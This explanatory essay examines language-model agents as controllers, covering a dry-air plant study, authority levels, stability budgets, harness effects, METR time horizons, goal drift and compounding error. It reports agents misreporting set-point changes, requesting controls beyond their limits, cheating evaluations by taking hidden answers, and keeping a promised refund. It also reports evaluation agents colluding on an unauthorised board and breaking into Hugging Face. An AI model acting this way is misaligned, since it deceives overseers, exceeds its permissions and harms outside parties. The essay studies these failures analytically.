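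### The plant and its limits

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested language-model agents on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, much like the equipment used for industrial dry rooms. A rotor containing a moisture-absorbing material dries the air, and an air handler then cools, heats or humidifies it. An industrial computer runs this equipment, and the agent could change one of the computer's set points. The agent was therefore the slow loop in a stack of control loops, like the part of a driverless taxi's software that chooses a lane and leaves the steering to a faster loop.

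One task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber. The dew point is the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense, so a higher dew point means moister air. The other task was to warm the chamber slightly.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point from below −24.0 °C into a band of −24.0 to −21.0 °C | Raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C |
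| Counted as success | Entering that band | Entering a band 0.3 to 0.9 °C above the previous hour's average |
| Set point the agent could change | Humidity of the air handler, 3% to 7% | Temperature of the supply air, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 | 4 |
| Time to reach it after the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

A separate program, the runner, gave the agent its task and prompted it every ten minutes to continue. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, its time ran out, five commands in a row failed the safety checks, or one of the plant's safety rules stopped it. The runner then restored the original set point.

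Every command went through a safety layer, a fixed program between the agent and the plant. It checked whether the agent could change that set point in that run, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then limited the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and how soon one change could follow another. If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value, read it back and logged it. Joo and Kim told the agent the goal but not which set point it could change or by how much, so it had to learn this from refused commands.

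In the temperature task, the supply air temperature was limited to a total change of 3 °C. Each extra degree eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so 3 °C warms it by about 0.5 °C. That is less than the requested 0.6 °C but enough to enter the band.

### Twelve successes in fourteen runs

The agents brought the controlled variable into its band in 12 of the 14 runs. Both failed runs were in the temperature task and began with the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, after other researchers had used it during the day. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Joo and Kim conclude that neither run shows whether the band could have been reached.

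Reaching a band is weaker evidence of control than holding a variable there against disturbances. In one dew-point run, the agent raised the humidity set point from 5% to 6%, read that the dew point was nearing the upper part of the band, and lowered the set point to 5.5%. This is feedback, since the second command depended on the result of the first. In another run that night, the agent raised the set point to 6% and left it there, which a timer could have done. Powers's test would require someone to disturb the plant deliberately during a run, and nobody did. The plant's own faster loops presumably dealt with most of the small disturbances that arose.

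The study also lacks a fair comparison for the temperature result. The chamber has a time constant of about three hours, so it completes about 63% of a change in that time. If it responded as a simple exponential, a 3 °C increase in the supply air would warm it by at most 0.17 °C in the first hour. Yet four runs rose by at least 0.3 °C in about that time. Either the chamber responds faster at first than a single time constant implies, or it was already warming. Similar runs with an unchanged set point would show how much of the rise the agent caused. The closest the study has is the failed run in which the agent issued no command, but the chamber started that run above its equilibrium temperature, so it is a poor comparison for the four successful runs.

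The agents also tried to act more widely than the runs allowed. The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a set point that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one exceeded the step limit. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled-water set point, which, under the plant's guidance, should be adjusted together with the supply air. The agents were therefore following what they had read about the plant, and knowing more about how its parts connect gave them more controls to try. One temperature run ended because the agent kept requesting changes after using up its allowance.

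### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported set-point changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its replies described five changes and, for four of them, gave a value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it read that the set point had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

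Joo and Kim had two language models check the factual claims in each reply against the runner's prompt and the outputs of any tools called by that point. They ran most of the tests with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of about 750 billion parameters. Between 24% and 68% of its claims in a run were unsupported, and many of these were statements about the plant in replies without a tool call. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI that took readings from the plant at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. It attempted only the dew-point task, so the two models' results are not fully comparable. It was also one of the two judges, but the two judges' scores were almost perfectly correlated across runs.

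Changing the harness seemed to lower the unsupported share. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the runner put the current readings into every prompt and prompted the model again when a reply had no tool call. The unsupported share was 31% to 38% in these runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without the additions. However, the two runs were also shorter.

These errors matter for control as well as for honesty. If the harness keeps a false report in the history, the next call to the model starts from the wrong set point, and the controller waits for an effect that cannot come. A thermostat cannot make this mistake because it has no way to report a change to the heater without making it. In a tool loop, the model writes both its commands and its reports as text, and only a correctly formed command affects the plant. Joo and Kim recommend treating the safety layer's log, not the agent's account,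 as the record of what happened.

### Five levels of authority

The plant agent chose set points for other controllers. This is a different kind of power from sensing or changing many variables, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, by Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu, divides it into five levels.

| Level | What the system can change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A thermostat with a fixed rule |
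| 2 | Its memory and the parameters of its rule | A thermostat that learns how fast the house warms and adjusts its gain |
| 3 | Which tool or control rule it uses, from a fixed set | A controller that calls a route planner when it predicts a large error |
| 4 | How its parts connect | A controller that inserts a program to estimate a missing reading |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | A controller that decides to save energy instead of holding 21 °C |

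Each level includes the capabilities of those below it and requires harder mathematics than the one below. A Level 1 system follows one unchanging rule. At Level 3 the rule can switch from one form to another, and at Level 5 the target changes as well.

Eslami and Yu classify accumulated context as Level 2 and tool use as Level 3. The plant agent had both, since its history grew during a run and it chose which readings to request. It could not alter its weights, the safety layer or the goal that Joo and Kim gave it. It therefore belongs at Level 3, though it also chose the order of its tool calls, which is partly a Level 4 trait.

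If we treat the air handler's control loop as the system, however, the agent had a power that belongs to Level 5, the highest level. Eslami and Yu count the targets a controller follows as part of its goals, and the agent changed the air handler's target. The agent's level therefore depends on which loop we choose. The agent could not adjust the air handler's gain or rearrange its parts, so over that loop it had a small part of Level 5 without the powers of Levels 2 to 4. This is hard to reconcile with a ladder in which each level includes the one below it. A list of what a system may change, with the limits on each change, would describe the agent better.

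The levels also don't account for the size of the change an agent can make or of the system it controls. An agent allowed to move a target by three degrees is at the same level as one allowed to move it by thirty, and an agent for one chamber is at the same level as one for a city's heating.

### How more authority can destabilise a loop

More authority gives a controller more possible responses, and it may need them according to Ashby's law. But more authority can also make a working loop unstable. One cause is delay. If an agent searches documents, reasons at length or consults other programs before acting, it acts on an older reading.

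Suppose a room is 4 °C too warm, and once per cycle an agent corrects the temperature by the full error shown in its latest reading. The table gives the error after each cycle.

| Age of the reading | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cycle old | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Two cycles old | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

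With current readings, the agent removes the error at once. With readings one cycle old, it corrects an error that it has already removed, and the room's temperature swings back and forth indefinitely. With readings two cycles old, the swings grow. The agent can still use old readings if it makes smaller corrections. If it corrects by a quarter of the error, readings one cycle old give errors of 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75 °C over the first four cycles, and the temperature settles.

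Switching is another cause, even when each controller works perfectly alone. Suppose an agent can choose between two controllers for a dry room, with temperature and humidity errors measured on a common scale. At each step, the drying controller removes both errors, but the heat from drying creates a new temperature error twice the size of the old humidity error. The cooling controller also removes both, but creates a new humidity error twice the size of the old temperature error. Either controller, used alone, brings both errors to zero within two steps.

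Suppose the agent follows the seemingly sensible rule of drying the air when humidity has the larger error and cooling it when temperature does. If it starts with a humidity error of 1 and no temperature error, drying leaves a temperature error of 2, cooling turns that into a humidity error of 4, and drying turns that into a temperature error of 8. After ten steps the error is 1,024. If the agent had to keep using each controller for at least two steps, both errors would vanish before it could switch.

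Eslami and Yu express this requirement as a minimum average time between switches, called the dwell time:

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ).

Here γ is the rate at which each controller reduces error when left running, ν is the largest factor by which a switch can increase the measure of error, ρ is how fast the agent adapts its parameters, and L is how sensitive the loop is to that adaptation. Faster adaptation makes the denominator smaller, so the agent must switch less often. Delay has a similar effect. Eslami and Yu therefore describe a stability budget, in which adaptation, delay, switching and changes of goal all use up part of the same margin γ.

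They tested this in a simulation with two controllers that are each stable. Without adaptation or delay, the formula gives a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds, and the simulated boundary between stable and unstable behaviour was close to that. They then combined all three effects:

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Margin γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
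| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 seconds) | 1.971 (every 0.4 seconds) |
| What is left | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The simulated system settled when the budget was positive and diverged when it was negative, but these two cases don't show that a negative budget reliably predicts instability. Under the theorem, a positive budget is enough for stability, but a system with a negative budget may also be stable. The margin of 0.609 is also doubtful, because it was calculated for the slower controller without the delayed part of its feedback. With that part included and the delay set to zero, errors under this controller shrink at only about 0.10 per second. That is too slow to keep the budget positive in the stable case, so the reported numbers don't guarantee stability.

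An ordinary on-off thermostat already has one of the remedies that Eslami and Yu propose. Its heater cannot switch rapidly, because the room needs time to cross the gap between the two switching temperatures. The plant's safety layer similarly enforces a wait between changes and limits the size of each step. Joo and Kim did not derive those limits from a stability theorem, and a ten-minute cycle is short for a chamber with a three-hour time constant. But the limits would still apply if a different model issued commands far more often.

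### The Cartesian cut

Most of what kept the plant agent within bounds was outside the language model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this separation between the model and the software around it as the defining feature of current agents. A model trained mainly to predict text produces plans and tool calls. A separately engineered program turns them into actions and controls permissions, retries, memory and stopping. The paper names the boundary after Descartes's division between mind and body, but uses the name only to describe software.

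In animals, by contrast, prediction developed in the service of control. Circuits in the spinal cord stabilise posture without any information about where the animal is going, while higher circuits adjust them through dense connections in both directions. Each circuit has its own internal state and learns in its own way. In a language-model agent, a number that matters for control, such as how many retries remain, affects the model's choices only if the harness writes it into the text.

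*The Cartesian Cut* calls this narrow channel the symbol bottleneck. The server logs each of the plant's 42 named points about once every 15 seconds, which produces about 1,680 values per ten-minute cycle. The model receives only the values it requests or the harness includes. A few recent values may be enough for a slow chamber, but a car changing lanes at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres if the model spent five seconds reading and writing text. A harness can summarise fast signals, for example as a trend, but its designer must know in advance which summary the model will need.

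Behaviour also depends on how the harness presents information, a problem the paper calls wrapper sensitivity. Besides the live runs, Joo and Kim tested four models on nine tasks based on the plant's records, such as diagnosing a real fault. With a written description of the plant in the prompt, the models averaged 0.777 of the available points. When the sentences of that description were shuffled, the average fell to 0.685.

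The paper lists two more drawbacks. A model trained on records of what people did may write fluently about a procedure but be poor at judging whether it will work on particular equipment. Also, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice, so the text channel can look more informative than it is.

The separation also has large benefits. Human text records procedures, corrections and warnings from centuries of control, so the model doesn't have to discover them by trial and error on a real plant. Because every action crosses the boundary as text, engineers can log it, block it or limit its rate without retraining the model, and the safety layer did so 25 times.

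*The Cartesian Cut* describes two alternatives to the present design. In bounded services, such as chatbots, the model gives advice and people take any action. Integrated agents, such as robots that map camera images directly to movement, learn more of the control themselves. They may depend less on fragile wrappers, but they offer fewer points at which someone outside can intervene. The paper leaves open which design will work best. It also notes that today's agents are already moving toward integration. When developers reward a model for completing long sequences of tool calls, the model can learn when to retry or stop, even though the harness still carries out the calls.

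### Does the grade belong to the model or to the whole?

A language model can adjust an air handler if it has the tools to do so, but without tools the same weights can only produce text. Anyone reporting a score for breadth, duration or authority therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the model, the harness, or both together with the plant.

The case for crediting the model is that changing the harness often makes little difference to success. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's own. The comparison used time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. With the model Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's harness in 50.7% of random resamples of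 the data. With GPT-5, Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that the same model's success rates in different harnesses were within 8 percentage points of each other.

All the harnesses in these comparisons work and give the model suitable tools. The comparisons show that one good harness can often replace another, but not that the model could do without one.

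*The Scaffold Effect* also provides evidence for crediting the harness. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses. Typical failures also depended on the harness. One tended to produce reasoning errors, another ran out of turns, and a third got stuck in idle loops. The same patterns appeared with both models tested. Success rates alone would not show these differences, which affect how long an agent can run on a fixed budget and how much supervision it needs.

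The information a harness gives a model can matter more than the model's size. In Joo and Kim's recorded tasks, models that received only numerical addresses and raw values nearly always made the most plausible misjudgement. Adding names and units raised the share of trials that avoided it by 54.6 percentage points, to 60.5%, and the written description raised it to 80.2%. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.737 with that description, while the largest model scored 0.672 without it. The description stated the answers to several tasks, so the comparison shows the value of relevant information but doesn't show that a small model can work out as much as a large one.

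Zhu and Cai assign the grade to the whole. They define the thing under test as a combination of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates the task, and hold that agency is a property of that configured system. The strongest evidence for this view is that the contributions of model and harness do not simply add up. Joo and Kim supplied the plant's description either as text in the prompt or through tools that the model could use to look things up:

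| Model | Score with text | Score with look-up tools | Trials in which it used the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 27 of 27 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.765 | 0.737 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.737 | 0.407 | 23 of 27 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.712 | 0.486 | 2 of 27 |

Replacing the text with tools raised GLM-5.2's score by 0.02 and lowered EXAONE's by 0.23. This widened the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.43, so neither the effect of the tools nor the difference between the models can be given as a single number. The look-up tools gave access to some extra information, but no task required it.

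If we measured breadth of sensing by listing tools, all four models would get equal credit for access to the plant's description, even though EXAONE hardly ever used it. The measure should include what a system actually reads when a task calls for it, not everything its harness makes available.

Grading the whole system again requires deciding where its boundary lies. If the system includes the plant's industrial computer, much of the success in the dew-point task is due to equipment that controlled humidity before anyone connected a language model. The system keeps its own ten-minute schedule only if it also includes the runner, the program that prompts the agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that a system of simple agents, people and surroundings can have abilities that none of its parts has. If so, a high score for the system is weak evidence of what any one part can do.

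A score can describe the harness, the model or the whole system. The harness mostly determines breadth of action. If Joo and Kim had allowed a second set point, the agent's breadth would have doubled with the same model weights. Success at holding a variable on target should be credited to the whole system, because no part closes the control loop alone. Skill at choosing actions can be credited to the model, provided that testers try it in several harnesses and report the range of results. They could also replace the model with a simple rule, such as raising the set point by one step whenever the dew point is below the band, and keep everything else the same. If the rule also succeeded in all eight dew-point runs, success on the task would be weak evidence of the language model's skill.

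Scoring the model separately is also useful for safety assessments. *The Cartesian Cut* warns that poor tools can make a model appear less capable than it is, and that a minor repair to the harness may then produce a large gain. A low score for the current combination of model and harness therefore doesn't put an upper limit on what the same model could control with a different harness.

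## Agents that run for hours or days

The plant agents ran for at most a few hours, and a program prompted them every ten minutes. Other agents built on the same kind of tool loop now work on software and research for many hours with little supervision. A claim about how long such an agent can work may refer to the length of the task, the time between human interventions, or how long the agent keeps the same goal.

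Suppose a library asks an agent to move its catalogue to a new format without losing any records. The job would take a skilled programmer ten hours. The agent finishes in two, and a librarian corrects it once, after 40 minutes. For the last half hour, it deletes every record that won't convert, which lets it finish sooner.

| Quantity | Value here | What could change it without any change in the agent |
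|---|---|---|
| Length of the task in human working time | 10 hours | A different choice of people to time |
| Longest stretch without human correction | 80 minutes | A more watchful librarian |
| Time for which the goal stayed fixed | 90 minutes | A catalogue with no awkward records |

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the task. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs an agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

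p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, p(t) the agent's success rate, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness of the decline.

An agent's time horizon is different from how long it runs or how long it stays in control. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the problems. By the same rule, a thermostat that holds a room at 21 °C for twenty years is doing a very short task over and over.

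METR estimated the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because its task suite cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Even the Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to estimate how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. The best models also complete most of the suite, so few tasks can distinguish between them.

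Cheating made the next measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

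| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considered none of these values robust. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives a value far above the range in which the suite is reliable.

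The choice also depends on which variable we think the agent controls. Cheating is effective if the agent is trying to get a high score, but it is a failure if the agent is trying to solve the task as set. To tell which goal the agent has, a tester needs cases in which the two goals require different actions, as with the chatbot that might be defending either its accuracy or its user's approval.

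METR has since moved toward harder tasks. Its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 used five such tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability on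 tasks that call for judgement.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with task length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

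### From test tasks to daily work

Agents do less well on the tasks that researchers actually give them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed its own researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

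In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to the problem. An engineer who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Naam points out that tenfold is still much less than 33-fold. However, he derived the benchmark figures from general capability scores instead of measuring those models on METR's tasks, so conversion errors may account for some of the rest. The trend within OpenAI is also hard to interpret because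 researchers may give agents harder work as the models improve.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work in ways that matter for long runs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit resources, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent that does well when it can retry after a mistake may do much worse when one mistake ruins the job. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The results still support comparisons between models on software tasks of this kind, at least below 16 hours.

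### Time between human interventions

Anthropic measured running time directly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using millions of interactions with its agents. For Claude Code, its programming agent, it timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

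Anthropic concluded that agents could work with more autonomy than people give them. It compared the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimated horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that the two are not directly comparable. The comparison is weak evidence because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent that works five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not much longer than 42 minutes. The growth in turn length is better evidence. It was smooth instead of jumping with each new model, so habits and product design probably caused part of it.

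A long turn may also involve a human. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users have all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for problems.

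Turn length also doesn't distinguish between finishing a task and needing help. We can separate the two by dividing total running time by the number of interventions. Suppose 1,000 turns last three minutes each on average, and users interrupt 90 of them, or once every 33 minutes of work. In Anthropic's data, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while others happened because the user already had enough to continue. If the same share applies here, the agent needs this kind of help about once every 104 minutes. This figure would not fall just because the agent completed short, unassisted tasks faster.

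The combined running time of many agents is another misleading figure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's figures, reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. The higher figure is over 45 hours of work per day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four. Sixteen agents that each work for half an hour do eight hours of work in total, but no goal lasts longer than half an hour unless it is passed from one agent to another.

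### How long a goal stays fixed

An agent can keep running for hours after it has drifted from its assigned goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested for this in a stock-trading simulation by giving each agent a goal in its standing instructions, then exposing it to situations that favoured a competing goal. Every model tested drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

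As agents drifted from their goals, they also became more likely to continue patterns in the text. For example, an agent that has bought one kind of share two hundred times may keep buying it after the reason for doing so has gone, because the record usually continues with another purchase. A long history can therefore weaken an agent's control, even though it also gives the agent useful information. The harness may also drop the original instruction when it shortens the history, which changes the goal even without competing pressure.

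At 50 tokens a second, a model would write 100,000 tokens in 33 minutes, which is not long for a modern agent. The runs in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) were much longer, some over 20 million tokens. Agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going.

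Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the agents ran out of memory. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

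Later models have done much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, followed it with Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. The final balance depends on skill at pricing and bargaining as well as steadiness, so a higher balance does not by itself show that an agent pursued its goal for longer. Differences between runs of the same model are more informative. A model that makes $8,000 in nine runs and loses everything in the tenth knows how to run the business but does not always keep doing so.

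Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 told a customer a refund was coming and then kept the money. It was still pursuing profit, as instructed, but it did not keep to the ordinary standard of honesty that a shop owner would take for granted. A test that scores only the stated goal would miss this. Similarly, the catalogue agent kept converting records after it had stopped preserving them.

Testers could measure persistence by offering the agent a competing goal at regular intervals and recording when it first switches. If half the runs still pursued the original goal after six hours, six hours would be the half-life of that goal under that amount of pressure. The result has to include the amount of pressure, since an agent that is never offered a competing goal may keep its original one for a week without showing that it can resist pressure.

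### The arithmetic of error

Small errors limit long runs even when the goal stays fixed. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

S(n) = qⁿ.

With q = 0.99, success falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69, which is 3.1 times as many. This ratio equals ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, so it is the same for any fixed q close to 1.

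In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by h, the agent's half-life. Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's early results fairly well. Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts, and he suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

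The fit is poor for some later models. On its original suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the ratio between them is 10.7. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which gives a ratio of 5.5.

| Case | 80% success | 50% success | Ratio |
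|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps fail, no recovery | 22 steps | 69 steps | 3.1 |
| 1% of steps fail, agent repairs nine failures in ten | 223 steps | 693 steps | 3.1 |
| Half of tasks fail at 0.1% of steps and half at 5%, no recovery | About 10 steps | About 57 steps | About 6 |
| GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 289 minutes | 10.7 |

A high ratio is not necessarily a sign that the agent corrects its errors. In the table's second row, an agent that repairs nine failures in ten gets ten times as far at both success rates, so the ratio stays at 3.1. Recovery raises the ratio only if the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, for example because it learns how the code works.

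Differences between tasks can also raise it, without any recovery. In the table's third row, the hard tasks soon pull the average below 80%, while the easy ones keep it from falling much further for a long time. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Over six runs of each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, and little from when errors happened to occur.

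METR's curve may also partly explain the ratio for Opus 4.5. The model's 80% horizon falls in the range where Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a small change in success rate can move that horizon by many minutes.

The difference between the two models matters a great deal for agents that run for days. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the measured value. It also predicts success once in a thousand attempts on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 48 hours of human work. METR's curve, with k = 0.585 to match the measured ratio, predicts success once in five. So Opus 4.5 was less dependable on short tasks than constant hazard implies, but it may have been much better on very long ones. Neither 48-hour prediction can be trusted yet, because too few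 tasks of that length have been tested. METR's curve is also unreliable for very short tasks, where it puts the 99% horizon below seven seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks.

Checks along the way help far more than a slightly better success rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time. Suppose the harness tests the work after every 20 steps and, if anything is wrong, sends the agent back to the last good version. Each block of 20 succeeds 82% of the time, so the agent finishes after about 122 steps on average. This works only if the tests catch every error and the agent can undo what it did. An agent converting the catalogue can't start again, for example, if it has deleted the original records instead of working on a copy.

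To measure error correction, a tester could plant mistakes partway through a run, such as a wrong figure in a file the agent has already written. The share of planted mistakes that the agent finds and repairs would show how well it keeps the task on course, much as Powers's test shows how well a system holds a temperature. Comparing the share repaired for mistakes planted early and late would show whether recovery improves as the task goes on.

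### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what the agents did. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

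The evaluation gave the agents a limited range of systems to act on, but they also acted on another company's computers and on one another. A description of the test would therefore have badly understated their breadth of action. The isolation intended as a boundary became a disturbance that the agents got around while pursuing something else.

METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This explains why they went so far outside the test, with no need to assume a grievance against Hugging Face. Part of the evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote, which may not reflect what caused their actions. The 700 agents that took part could read one another's messages, so they did not each decide independently. A few may have found the way and the rest followed.

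The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No single agent had to run throughout the attack. A goal can outlast every agent that pursues it if one agent posts its findings and another continues the work. Testers should therefore record how long a goal persists in the messages and files that agents leave for one another, as well as how long each agent runs.

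Because the incident happened by accident, it shows what agents can do but not how often they would do it. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to repeat the evaluation in a closed copy of the same environment, varying whether the agents could communicate and whether they had a full description of the scorer. If attempts to leave the test became rare when the agents had that description, METR's account of the motive would be much better supported.

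### Goals that people set

The essay *Do AI Agents Have Minds?* (2026) objects that an agent's sub-goals have no meaning apart from the goals humans set. If that is right, a long run doesn't show an agent pursuing anything of its own. The catalogue agent repairs a faulty conversion program only because a library wants its records moved. Even the wish to understand the scorer makes sense only because OpenAI set a test with a score.

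The objection is right about where these goals come from, but something in the agent can still act toward them. A translator may look up a legal term only because a client wants a contract in French, but the translator still does the searching, notices that the first dictionary is out of date, and tries another. Control depends on this kind of adjustment, which we can observe without knowing who chose the goal.

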